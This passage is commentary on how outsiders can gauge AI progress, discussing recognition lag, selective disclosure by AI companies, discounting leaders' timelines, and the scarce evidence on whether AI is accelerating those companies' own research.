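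Recognition lag is counted from publication, so secrecy delays the start of the count without lengthening the lag. Even an outsider who reads everything on the day it appears is behind. This makes Yudkowsky's point about Fermi's reactor more relevant to AI now than it was in 2012. One of his readers objected that the possibility of a secret breakthrough isn't enough, since finding no sign of one should count at least a little against it. The objection is fair, but the absence of signs is weaker evidence when companies choose which signs to publish.

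Mowshowitz recommends that outsiders take the companies' word for their progress, but the companies gain customers and investors by sounding impressive. As a rough correction, Todd says that over the past 18 months, what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Even insiders have trouble measuring the pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

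Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has published less detail about its own use of AI than OpenAI has. The strongest recent evidence of acceleration therefore comes from one company and the strongest evidence against it from two others, and outsiders can't compare the three companies on the same measure.
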